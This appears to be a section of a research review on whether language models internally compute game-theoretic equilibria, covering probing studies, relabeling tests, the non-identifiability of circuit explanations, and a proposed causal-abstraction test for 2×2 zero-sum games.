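Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the models' failure to play equilibria to a circuit that is triggered by words and suppresses equilibrium play, "rather than missing competence". If so, the models should play close to equilibrium when the wording is neutral. They tested this on 48 random games with two actions per player, called Circle and Square, and compared how often the models chose each action over 50 rounds with the nearest equilibrium. Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of it in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B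 in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. They acknowledge that this shows no general ability to play equilibria, which undercuts their conclusion about competence.

The threshold of 0.1 is strict for mixed equilibria. If the equilibrium requires both players to mix evenly, even two perfect players would average a distance of about 0.125 after 50 rounds by chance. But in the 12 games with only a mixed equilibrium, 41 of the models' 48 average distances were at least twice that large.

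The activations in these neutral games also varied with surface features. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the lens to six of the games, the shape of the curve depended on whether Circle or Square came first in the prompt. The final probability was higher for whichever action the invented history had repeated.

### A stable estimate and an unstable choice

Sobotka and colleagues looked at an earlier step, the model's estimate of what its opponent will do. They had three open models play opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability, and recorded the activations just before the model named its own action. They then used linear probes, the same kind of simple formula they used to estimate equilibria, to predict the opponent's strategy from the activations. Here too, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers.

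The probes remained about as accurate when the actions were listed as B and A, or renamed Z and Y, but the choices still showed the bias toward the letter A mentioned earlier. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best response to the probe's estimate a probability above 90% when that action was called A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was called B.

In these games, the invariance seems to be lost between the model's estimate of its opponent and its choice. A test of answers alone can't show this, because a model that misjudged its opponent after the relabeling would fail in the same way. Playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

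The estimate also persists until the model chooses. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe that identified which of two opponent types the model faced improved suddenly around layer 30. The model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40, and the opponent's type was still readable in the last layers. Writing the estimated strategy into the prompt reduced the letter bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lacked the bias.

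Sobotka and colleagues compare the probes' average accuracy, which could stay the same under relabeling even if the estimates for individual games changed, just as a model's strategy can change with little effect on its reward. An estimate that a probe can read may also have little influence on the model's choice. When the researchers steered the activations toward a different opponent strategy, the model's choices moved closer to the expected ones in about 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance.

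Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, ran a stricter relabeling test on a small transformer they trained on the board game Othello. Half of its training games used the normal names for the squares and half used scrambled names. They fitted probes to read the contents of the board under each naming. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the best possible rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way.

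They then gave the model a game with normal names, rotated its activations partway through the calculation, and found that it predicted the correct moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. A single rotation worked at every layer except the last, so the model kept essentially the same representation of the board under both namings. But it had trained on both, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with unfamiliar names. The same method could test whether renaming the actions in a payoff table changes how a model represents the table.

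### Many algorithms can fit one network

Evidence of this kind may still not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks so they could list every possible explanation. One task was XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another could check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is. Both give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so no test of the answers can distinguish them.

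Examining the network's internals didn't distinguish between the algorithms either. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 smaller circuits that solved XOR on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, even when the researchers intervened on the intermediate steps.

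As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it's hard to guess which effect dominates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear at larger scales should show why.

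Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Matching a network to an algorithm requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate steps. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so a successful match is not evidence that the network implements that algorithm.

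Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that carrying out an algorithm is different from being well explained by it. In their theory of causal abstraction, a network carries out an algorithm if changing any intermediate step of the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. They accept that almost any algorithm passes this test if the map between its steps and the activations can be arbitrarily complicated. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system does with inputs that the researcher didn't use to find the map.

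Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who has to say whether two shapes and two faces are related in the same way, meaning that both pairs match or both pairs differ. If she compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that works only for the original pictures doesn't capture this ability. They see this as a reason to look first for simple maps, such as linear ones, which are more likely to match how the system uses the information.

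This reply is more useful for games than for XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is almost nothing new to predict, but a researcher can generate as many new payoff tables as needed.

### What a convincing test would have to show

No single source describes such a test for matrix games, but one can construct it using causal abstraction. The test needs a candidate algorithm with definite intermediate steps. A short one for 2×2 zero-sum games without a saddle point first computes the absolute difference between the two payoffs in each row. It then gives each row a probability equal to the *other* row's difference divided by the sum of the two differences. In [[3, −1], [−2, 1]], the differences are 4 and 3, so row 1 gets probability 3/7.

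A second game, [[2, −1], [−5, 4]], has differences of 3 and 9, so row 1 gets probability 9/12. The researcher runs the model on both games, finds the activations that seem to hold the difference for row 2, and copies them from the second game into the first. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the model uses this algorithm, its probability for row 1 in the first game should change from 3/7 to 9/(4 + 9) = 9/13. Neither game has that solution, so the model can't have produced it by recalling the solution to either one.

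The column player's strategy provides a check. If the model computes it from the differences within each column, the probability of column 1 should stay at 2/7. A change to 5/13 would suggest that the researcher had copied the payoffs in row 2 and not just their difference. Any solver would respond to new payoffs, so the researcher would learn little about the algorithm from that result.

The same approach could distinguish this algorithm from maximin, which compares the worst payoff in each row. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the worst payoffs from −1 and −2 to 9 and 8 but leaves the differences at 4 and 3. Both sets of numbers might be readable from the activations, so the researcher would have to change each set there and see which change alters the answer.

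The map would then have to work on new games, including reordered, shifted and rescaled ones, without further fitting. It should also explain mistakes, so if the activations encode a difference of 5 where the true difference is 4, the model should give the wrong answer that follows from 5. Researchers should search just as thoroughly for rival algorithms, and changes along random directions should have much weaker effects than changes along the chosen ones. Games with more actions would be harder to test because they lack an equally short formula and have many more candidate algorithms.

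No one appears to have published a test like this on a language model trained to solve matrix games. Nie and colleagues base their case for computation on their model's answers. *Transformers as Game Players* (2024) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out two known algorithms for learning equilibria in zero-sum games, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces those weights.

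Liu and colleagues simplified their NfgTransformer, a network trained to find equilibria, and visualized which parts of the game it gave weight to at each stage, in 22 kinds of game with ten actions per player. Such visualizations can suggest what algorithm the network uses, but only an intervention can show that its answer depends on the pattern they reveal. Sobotka and colleagues intervened on their models' estimates of the opponent's strategy, but not on the equilibrium estimates.

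The model trained by Nie and colleagues would be a good one to test because a researcher could run the same interventions with its adapters on and off. Comparing the results would help show whether training created the calculation or taught the model to use one it already had.
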